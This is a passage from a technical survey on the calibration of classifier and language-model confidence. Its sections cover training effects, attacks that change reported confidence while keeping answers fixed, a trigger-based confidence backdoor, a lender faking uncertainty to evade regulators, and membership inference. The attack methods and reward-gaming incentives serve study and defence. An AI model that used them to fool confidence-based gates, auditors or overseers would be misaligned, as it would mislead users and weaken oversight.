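| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model solved 9 of the 87 remaining open conjectures, but its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, while giving every conjecture a probability of 0.103 would have scored 0.093. The probabilities were much better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The band averages imply an $r$ of about 0.27. The model solved 24% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 0.75 or more, against 7% of the others, so the probabilities would have helped a mathematician with limited computing time choose which to try first.

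With only nine successes, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is greater, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems. The model also chose the conjectures and left out everything it rated below 50%. This narrowed the range of its confidence and may have lowered both $r$ and AUROC compared with a list someone else drew up.

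### A model's own answers and a user's

Models tend to be overconfident when they rate their own answers after giving them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models identical answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models then gave their confidence as P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

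Average confidence was higher for the "own" answers by 16 points with P(True), 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. The gap varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

Michael and colleagues may have seen the same effect in their results for supplied answers. Their prompt told each model that the supplied answer was its own, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence when only 52% of the answers were right. They did not test a version that attributed the answers to someone else, so the cause is uncertain.

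Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. In their tests this lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the format. But they presented all four options of every multiple-choice question as answers, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. A model that is right on 80% of the answers it chooses itself may not be overconfident, and the new framing could make it underconfident. The study measures calibration and average confidence but not discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the framing makes errors easier to find.

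### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Token probabilities are a less reliable measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. Once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer is C", the probability of writing C next is close to 1, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Both measures had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better.

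Yet token probabilities can rank answers better than stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave 97.7% of its answers the highest possible confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of the spread of its token probabilities reached 0.701. A *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, reached 0.837 at a middle layer, so the network contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not express.

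*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between token probabilities and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B after reasoning training. On questions like those in its training, the average probability of the model's answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence did no better than chance (0.50). The token probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but recalibration can fix that.

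Repeated sampling avoids both problems but takes more computation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared it with the alternatives on 50 graduate-level science questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement among samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence had the lowest average error rate across coverage levels, 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement. With 50 questions, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.31 runs from about 0.03 to 0.54, so the study doesn't establish which method is best.

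Rewording the question is another way to test whether an answer is stable. Kissling and colleagues asked about each fact in five wordings and averaged the model's confidence over them, counting zero for wordings that led to a different answer. The calibration error fell from 0.086 to 0.048 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.193 to 0.053 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Pooling the wordings can also change the model's final answer, so these gains do not come only from better confidence estimates. Kissling and colleagues report no AUROC.

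Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor sign of accuracy when the model repeats the same mistake. It also measures something different from how the model reacts to a challenge. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* studied, P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it hardly moved when the user asked again or agreed. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer with an alternative. Analysts who combine several confidence measures should therefore check on labelled data that each one adds information.

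### What training does to confidence

Training a language model to predict text produces a *base* model, which developers then train on instructions and on people's preferences between replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models from the two stages on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Instruction-tuned accuracy | Instruction-tuned ECE |
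|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy and worsened calibration in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. The favourable P(True) result of 2022 still holds for some base models, with an ECE of 0.027 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.021 for Gemma 3 4B. After instruction tuning, the ECE rose to 0.113 and 0.655, respectively. One explanation, from earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, is that the systems that score replies during training give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are right.

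Reasoning training is another cause of overconfidence. Developers typically give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model is trained to guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so there is no penalty for claiming to be 95% sure of that guess.

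Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include the Brier score. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $F$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = Y - (F - Y)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p - p(1-F)^2 - (1-p)F^2$. This is highest when $F = p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

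Not every scoring rule has this second property. If we replace the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an honest answer earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0, so a model could earn more that way than by seriously attempting a hard question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found in experiments that badly designed rewards reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions. Some rewards without this flaw still push models towards overconfidence, and others towards underconfidence.

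Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
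| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and improved both calibration and discrimination. Ordinary reasoning training also lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, probably because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. It made calibration worse on other questions, where accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. Many real tasks lack a warning sign as useful as a missing paragraph, so the HotpotQA figures may overstate how reliable the model's confidence would be on such tasks.

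Later experiments gave less encouraging results on new kinds of question. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics with the ordinary reward, the Brier reward, and a new method in which the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. The new method penalises any gap between the model's confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

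For Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside mathematics, the ECE was 0.50 with the ordinary reward, 0.20 with the Brier reward and 0.16 with the new method. AUROC rose only from 0.50 with the ordinary reward to 0.54 with either of the other two. The new method's Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. Training had mostly brought the model's confidence down closer to its accuracy.

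Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC outside mathematics of 0.55 under the ordinary reward, 0.66 under the Brier reward and 0.69 under the new method. A version of Llama 8B also improved, from 0.52 to 0.64, but the Brier reward lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 59.5% to 52.1%. The new method recovered more than half of that loss.

A model trained to state how often its own samples agree can learn to report high confidence even when it is wrong. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B got all ten samples right on 48% of questions and all ten wrong on 36%. Nearly all the training targets were high, probably because the model was consistent even when it was wrong, and it learned to say 95% whatever the question. Targets based on correctness would have included many low values.

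Developers who train with a calibration reward should measure AUROC as well as ECE, on questions unlike those in the training data. If only ECE has improved, recalibrating the original model might have achieved as much without risking its accuracy.

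## An adversary who changes the reported confidence

The correlation $r$ is an average over a test set, so it does not protect users against an attacker who chooses which cases to submit. An attacker who has found the 15 inputs on which classifier B is wrong at confidence 0.98 can submit only those. B's accuracy at 0.98 is then zero, while its published $r$ is still 0.78. The certified 3.1% limit on B's error rate does not protect users either.

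An attacker who can check B's answers has to try about 67 ordinary inputs, on average, to find one confident error, and can then submit it as often as they like. If the attacker adds 50 of these errors to 1,000 ordinary cases, the error rate at 0.98 confidence rises from 2% to 8%. Over all 1,050 cases, $r$ falls only to 0.66, which would still look respectable.

Attackers can also make their own cases, by altering an input slightly so that the classifier gives the same answer with a different confidence.

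### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced this kind of attack on image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. They moved images that the classifier labelled correctly closer to the boundary between two labels, and images it labelled wrongly further from the boundary, without letting any image cross it. The attack worked against softmax confidence, ensembles, and SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to abstain.

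Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied such attacks more systematically. Suppose the classifier gives input $x$ the label $k$, and let $p_j$ be its probability for label $j$. The attacker looks for an altered input $\tilde{x}$ that minimises a loss, subject to two constraints:

$$\|\tilde{x}-x\| < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{label}(\tilde{x}) = k.$$

The first keeps the change small and the second keeps the answer the same. The loss depends on the type of attack:

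- An *underconfidence attack* minimises $p_k(\tilde{x}) - \max_{j\neq k} p_j(\tilde{x})$, the lead of the chosen label over the runner-up.
- An *overconfidence attack* minimises $1 - p_k(\tilde{x})$.
- A *maximum miscalibration attack* lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, so the attacker has to know which are which.
- A *random confidence attack* draws a target confidence at random for each input and pushes the confidence towards it.

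In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities. They try a small change to the image, keep it if the loss falls and the label stays the same, and repeat. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate useful changes directly from its gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output.

Maximum miscalibration has a simple theoretical limit. With $K$ labels, the lowest possible confidence is $1/K$. If a classifier has accuracy $q$, and the attacker pushes every right answer down to $1/K$ and every wrong one up to 1, the ECE is

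$$q\left(1-\frac1K\right) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

This is close to 1 when there are many labels. In that extreme case $r$ is −1, because every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one.

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two kinds of network on three image datasets: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories) and German traffic signs. The table shows their results for one network, ResNet-50, when the attacker sees only its outputs. Each cell gives the ECE, then the average confidence.

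| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052, 0.916 | 0.035, 0.936 | 0.019, 0.980 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540, 0.465 | 0.361, 0.605 | 0.396, 0.591 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124, 0.996 | 0.028, 0.992 | 0.029, 0.998 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606, 0.502 | 0.397, 0.618 | 0.419, 0.597 |
| Random confidence | 0.558, 0.514 | 0.344, 0.638 | 0.399, 0.599 |

Accuracy was 88.1%, 96.6% and 97.2% on the three sets, and no attack changed it.

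A low ECE does not rule out an attack that gives wrong answers high confidence. The overconfidence attack looks harmless in this table, and on Caltech-101 it even improved the ECE, because the network had been slightly underconfident and raising every confidence brought the average closer to its accuracy. But with an average confidence of 0.992 and 3.4% of answers wrong, the wrong answers must have had an average confidence of at least about 0.76.

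Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with confidence near 0.90, the attacker needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the averages were 20 and 884. Larger networks generally took more queries to attack but ended up with similar calibration errors.

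Software that detects altered images was less reliable against these attacks than against attacks that change the label. On CIFAR-100, one detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 against label-changing attacks to 0.71 against the underconfidence attack and 0.52 against the overconfidence attack. Another detector did better against the two confidence attacks, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.78.

### What the attacks do to a system that abstains

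An attacker can make a selective prediction system accept wrong answers or overload human reviewers with cases they did not need to see. Suppose the user has recalibrated B, so that its two confidence values are 0.98 and 0.26. An error has a loss of 8 and a review has a loss of 1, so the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.875. In the table, the attacker can alter all 1,000 inputs and always succeeds.

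| Attack | Accepted | Errors accepted | Sent to reviewers | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 15 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Underconfidence | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Overconfidence | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 200 | 200 | 800 | 2.40 |

B's answers are the same in every row, so its accuracy stays at 80% and someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. An attacker who controls only a tenth of the inputs could send about 75 extra cases to the reviewers, increasing their workload by 30%.

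All three attacks change coverage, which is easy to monitor. But an attacker who knows the right answers can keep coverage constant by raising the confidence of the 185 wrong answers that the system normally rejects and lowering the confidence of 185 right answers that it normally accepts. Coverage stays at 75%, and overall accuracy and average confidence do not change. Yet 200 of the 750 accepted predictions are now wrong, or 27%, and $r$ is −0.29. Staff who grade a random sample of accepted predictions would soon discover the errors.

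In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out that operators who monitor a model's calibration may withdraw the model from service if its calibration suddenly gets worse. An attacker who wants to shut the system down can therefore distort its confidence without causing any wrong answers.

### Attacks on language models

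In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that answer questions about images. They altered each colour value in the image by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, and required every character of the model's answer to stay the same. The attacker had full access to the model. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, three sets of questions, and seven ways of computing confidence, including the token probabilities of the answer and probes of the network's internal activity.

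Each test pool had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 for each of the 12 combinations of model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in all 12, so a wrong answer nearly always had higher confidence than a right one.

A real attacker often doesn't know which answers are right, but can use the model's confidence as a guide. The attacker lowers the confidence of answers the model is confident in and raises the confidence of the rest. Completely reversing the order of the confidence values would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, so this attack does more damage when the original confidence is more informative. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this version of the attack on only two of the seven measures. The reversal was incomplete,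 and AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

They also tested a gate that accepts or rejects answers by confidence, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, accepting every answer would have been better than using the gate in all 12 combinations when the attacker targeted the gate itself, and in eight when the attacker targeted only the token probabilities.

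Keeping the answer fixed constrains only the most likely token at each step, so the attack may have changed the model's other probabilities a great deal. The researchers therefore also limited how far the whole distribution over next tokens could move. For one of the probes, 62% of the effect remained under the looser of two limits and 36% under the tighter one.

The attack needs a copy of the model and a separate search for each image, and the altered images do not work well against other models. It was less successful on long answers, where two of the four models' probes kept an AUROC of about 0.6. The study did not test confidence based on agreement among repeated samples.

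Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence that language models state in words or numbers. They edited the question by replacing words with synonyms, adding typos, and swapping or deleting words, and kept the edits that lowered the stated confidence, even if the answer also changed. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, both now old, on medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions that need several steps of reasoning.

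The attack that randomly replaced, swapped and deleted words lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions. It also changed 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones, so anyone monitoring accuracy would have a good chance of noticing it. On GPT-4o, the same attack lowered confidence on 37.9% of questions, by 11.1 points, and changed 13.3% of the right answers.

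A second type of attack adds a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The attacker finds the string by trial and error, without access to the model's internals. Once added, the string affects every later user. In the most successful case, it lowered Llama's average confidence by 29.5 points, but it also changed all the answers that had been right. A more natural-sounding string lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 6.7 points on average and changed 6.5% of the right answers, so it would be harder to notice.

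Stated confidence sometimes withstood the attacks because it hardly depended on the question. Deleting most of the words in a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points, even though the answers often changed. This stability doesn't help a user find errors. Explicit instructions to behave differently had a much larger effect, so an attacker who controls the prompt may be able to simply ask for higher or lower confidence.

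An attacker can also tamper with a language model during training. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a *backdoor* that leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a secret trigger, which changes the model's confidence. Tests on ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor, because those questions do not contain the trigger.

### A provider that fakes uncertainty

The attacker may also be the organisation that runs the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would attract regulators' attention by rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for these applicants, then sends them through a slow and demanding review in the hope that they give up. Official figures show few rejections, and the model's accuracy looks fine.

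Their attack, *Mirage*, retrains the model in the ordinary way on everyone outside the targeted group. Inside the group, it trains the model to give the right label a probability of only

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of labels, and to divide the rest equally among the others. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the right label gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still gives the right answer, so the lender also keeps an accurate private estimate of who would repay.

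A regulator could check this by comparing confidence with accuracy, but the lender may refuse to hand over its model or may report false confidence values. *Confidential Guardian* addresses both problems with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

1. The provider commits to a model, so that it cannot swap in another one later.
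2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known right answers, and the provider proves that its confidence values for them came from that model.
3. The provider sorts the cases into bins by confidence and proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a public limit.
4. The auditor learns whether the model passed, and nothing else about it.

The audit has to test whether the confidence values are calibrated, as well as prove that they came from the model. Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that a provider can always build a network with artificially low confidence in a chosen region. Those low values would come from the model itself, so proving their origin would not expose the manipulation.

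The table gives results on four data sets. The gap in the second-to-last column is for the bin that contains the confidence value the attacker chose.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
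| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |
| Type of object (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 s |

Calibration error rose in every test, while accuracy hardly changed. But some of the rise seems to be a side effect that a more careful attacker might avoid. Willows make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 images, so they can account for at most 0.01 of the ECE. The ECE rose by 0.116, so the retraining must also have changed the network's confidence on other images.

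Checking each bin separately makes small groups easier to detect, but a bin's gap can still understate a group's miscalibration. In the loan test, the model was right for 94% of the targeted borrowers at a confidence of about 0.6, a gap of roughly 0.34. The gap for the whole bin was only 0.114, probably because it also contained borrowers about whom the model was genuinely unsure. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a group should check that group's calibration by itself.

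The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted people. The attack became harder to detect as the researchers removed more of them. An auditor who doesn't know whom the provider has targeted may easily collect too few. Letting the provider supply the data is cheaper, but the auditor must then trust the provider to include everyone.

Failing the audit does not prove dishonesty either, since models are often miscalibrated unintentionally. A provider could also pass by making the model less accurate for the targeted group, until its accuracy matched its low confidence. Auditors would have to compare accuracy between groups to catch this.

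The time and communication required depend heavily on the size of the model. At the measured speed on a laptop, 1,000 loan cases would take about seven minutes. For the network that estimates age, 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days and require more than a terabyte of communication.

### Defences and their costs

Ordinary recalibration does not stop calibration attacks. Obadinma and colleagues compared several defences against maximum miscalibration. Some of their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 follow.

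| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

*Adversarial training* means training a network on altered inputs, usually ones designed to change its answer. It reduced the damage here but lowered accuracy by nine points. *Compression scaling*, the researchers' own method, moves low confidence values into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. It has the best ECE in the table, but it keeps the confidence values in the same order, so wrong answers would still rank above right ones after a maximum miscalibration attack.

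Adversarial training did better in a test by Emde and colleagues on ImageNet photographs. Their most damaging attack raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472, but raised an adversarially trained network's error only from 0.090 to 0.135. However, the adversarially trained network was less well calibrated than the ordinary one when neither was under attack.

Training a more robust probe inside a language model involves a similar trade-off. In one test by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, a lightly protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. More protection raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385, still worse than chance, and lowered the AUROC on clean images to 0.629. None of their probes was both informative on clean images and clearly better than chance under attack. They did not try retraining the whole model.

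A separate model can check the answers instead, as long as the attacker cannot access it. Averaged over 12 pairs of models, the checker's AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images altered to fool the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the checker's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had a copy of the checker. Operators should therefore keep the checker's scores private. Even without an attack, the checkers were less informative than the first models' own confidence usually was. Compressing images before classifying them also helps. It reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

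*Certification* gives a mathematical guarantee for small changes to the input. Emde and colleagues build on a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's answers. It uses those answers to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter the combined answer, and a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ on the confidence of prediction $n$. The guarantee holds except for a small, chosen probability of sampling error.

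The worst possible Brier score follows directly, because the attacker can do no better than push right answers to their lower bounds and wrong ones to their upper bounds:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac1N\left[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\right].$$

If an attacker can move each of classifier A's confidence values by up to 0.1 in either direction, the classifier's Brier score can rise from 0.150 to 0.220, which is worse than the 0.160 from reporting a constant confidence. Even a fairly tight limit on the attacker's changes can therefore leave a classifier with no guaranteed advantage over a constant confidence.

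The worst possible ECE is harder to find, because a small change in confidence can also move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it by numerical optimisation, which may miss the worst case, so the true maximum could be higher. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of them. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the certification method guarantees a right answer.

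| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The last column shows the better of two versions of networks that the researchers trained further on inputs designed to damage calibration. This training took only about 3% longer than comparable adversarial training, but it barely improved results on ImageNet.

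The guarantees are still weak. Even a radius of 1.00 does not cover every change of up to 8/255 per colour value, because changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount moves the image a distance of 1.74. At a radius of 1.00, the method guarantees a right answer for only slightly more than a third of images, and the ECE could still reach 0.47 or more on the predictions it covers. Certifying one image in these experiments also took 100,000 noisy copies, too many for most systems that must answer quickly.

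## An adversary who reads the reported confidence

An outsider can use published confidence values without tampering with them. The values can show whether a particular person's record was in the training data, make the model easier to copy, and point to inputs that the model probably gets wrong.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can do harm by itself. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has cancer.

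The attack works because models are usually more accurate and more confident on their training data than on new data. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports a gap of more than 25% in average confidence on a set of shopping records.

Suppose a classifier reports confidence above 0.95 for 60% of its training records and 20% of other records. Confidence above 0.95 is then three times as likely for a training record. An attacker who sees it can multiply the prior odds that the record was in the training data by this *likelihood ratio* of 3. If half the candidate records were in the training data, the probability of membership rises from 50% to 75%. If only one in 100 was, it rises from 1% to about 3%.

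The attacker has to find out how the target's confidence differs between records it was trained on and other records. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this with *shadow models*, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker chooses. They trained a second classifier to tell from a shadow model's output whether a record was in its training data, then applied that classifier to the target's output. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models built with Google's service from 10,000 shopping records, and 74% against models built with Amazon's.

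A single rule for all records has a weakness, because any good model will be confident about an easy record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each record:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Record the probability $p$ that each one gives to the record's true label, and convert it to log-odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
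3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the rest.
4. Query the target model and divide the height of the first curve at its value of $\ell$ by the height of the second.

The attacker is assumed to know the true label. Its probability is the same as the model's confidence whenever the model's answer is right.

In the example below, the target gives the true label a probability of 0.99 for both records. The log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 in every group.

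| Record | Typical probability without the record | Typical probability with it | Likelihood ratio at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0.993 | about 1 |
| Unusual | 0.50 | 0.98 | about 100 |

An adversary learns almost nothing about the ordinary record from the target's high confidence. For the unusual record, high confidence raises a prior probability of 1% to about 50%. People with unusual records are therefore the most exposed.

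### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

An attack can have a good average success rate without identifying anyone reliably. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to anyone.

They recommend reporting the *true-positive rate*, the share of training records the attack identifies, at a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of other records it wrongly flags. An attack that used one threshold for all records was 60% accurate against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Yet only 48% of the 1% of images it ranked most likely to be training images actually were. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images.

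At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the training images, and on CIFAR-100 it identified 27.6%. If one candidate in 100 was in the training data, 46% of the records flagged by an attack with the 8.4% true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate would be real members.

### How strong the attack is now

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that the likelihood-ratio attack is much weaker against carefully trained classifiers. They added standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied changes to the training images. In a third version, they started from a different network that was already trained on a large image collection. The last column gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

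| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, pretrained | 83.6% | 2.4% |

These figures still overstate a real attacker's success, because they use a threshold chosen with knowledge of the target's training data. A real attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the second CIFAR-10 version, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% but got an average of 0.033%. With one member per 100 candidates, about 67% of the flagged images were members on average. Repeated runs also flagged quite different images.

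Jebreel and Sánchez argue that such errors give individuals plausible deniability. That may help in court, but an insurer may not need proof if it can raise its estimate that someone has a disease from 1% to 67%. The attack's computing requirements are also falling. These tests used 256 shadow models. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train no extra models and instead adjust for each record's difficulty using the target's outputs on similar inputs.

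### Language models

An attacker targeting a language model usually tries to determine whether a passage of text was in the training data. The attacker uses the probability the model assigns to each word in the passage, rather than any confidence stated in its output.

Strong attacks on pretrained language models have had limited success. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the likelihood-ratio attack on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Frontier models are far larger, and training shadow copies of them would be prohibitively expensive.

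Many commercial models do not report their token probabilities, but an attacker can estimate them. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, repeatedly ask a model for the next word of a passage and count how often its answer matches or resembles the real one. They repeat this with two prefixes, one made of texts known to be in the training data and one of texts known not to be, because the two prefixes affect training passages differently from other passages.

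| Model | AUROC | True-positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.78 | 36.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.66 | 22.1% |

With ten samples per word and three versions of the context, a 32-word passage takes about 960 queries. The test used about 240 passages, half of them from outside the training data, so a 5% false-positive rate corresponds to five or six false alarms. That sample is too small to show how the attack would do at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Even at GPT-5-Chat's rate, if one passage in 100 was in the training data, only about 12% of the flagged passages would have come from it.

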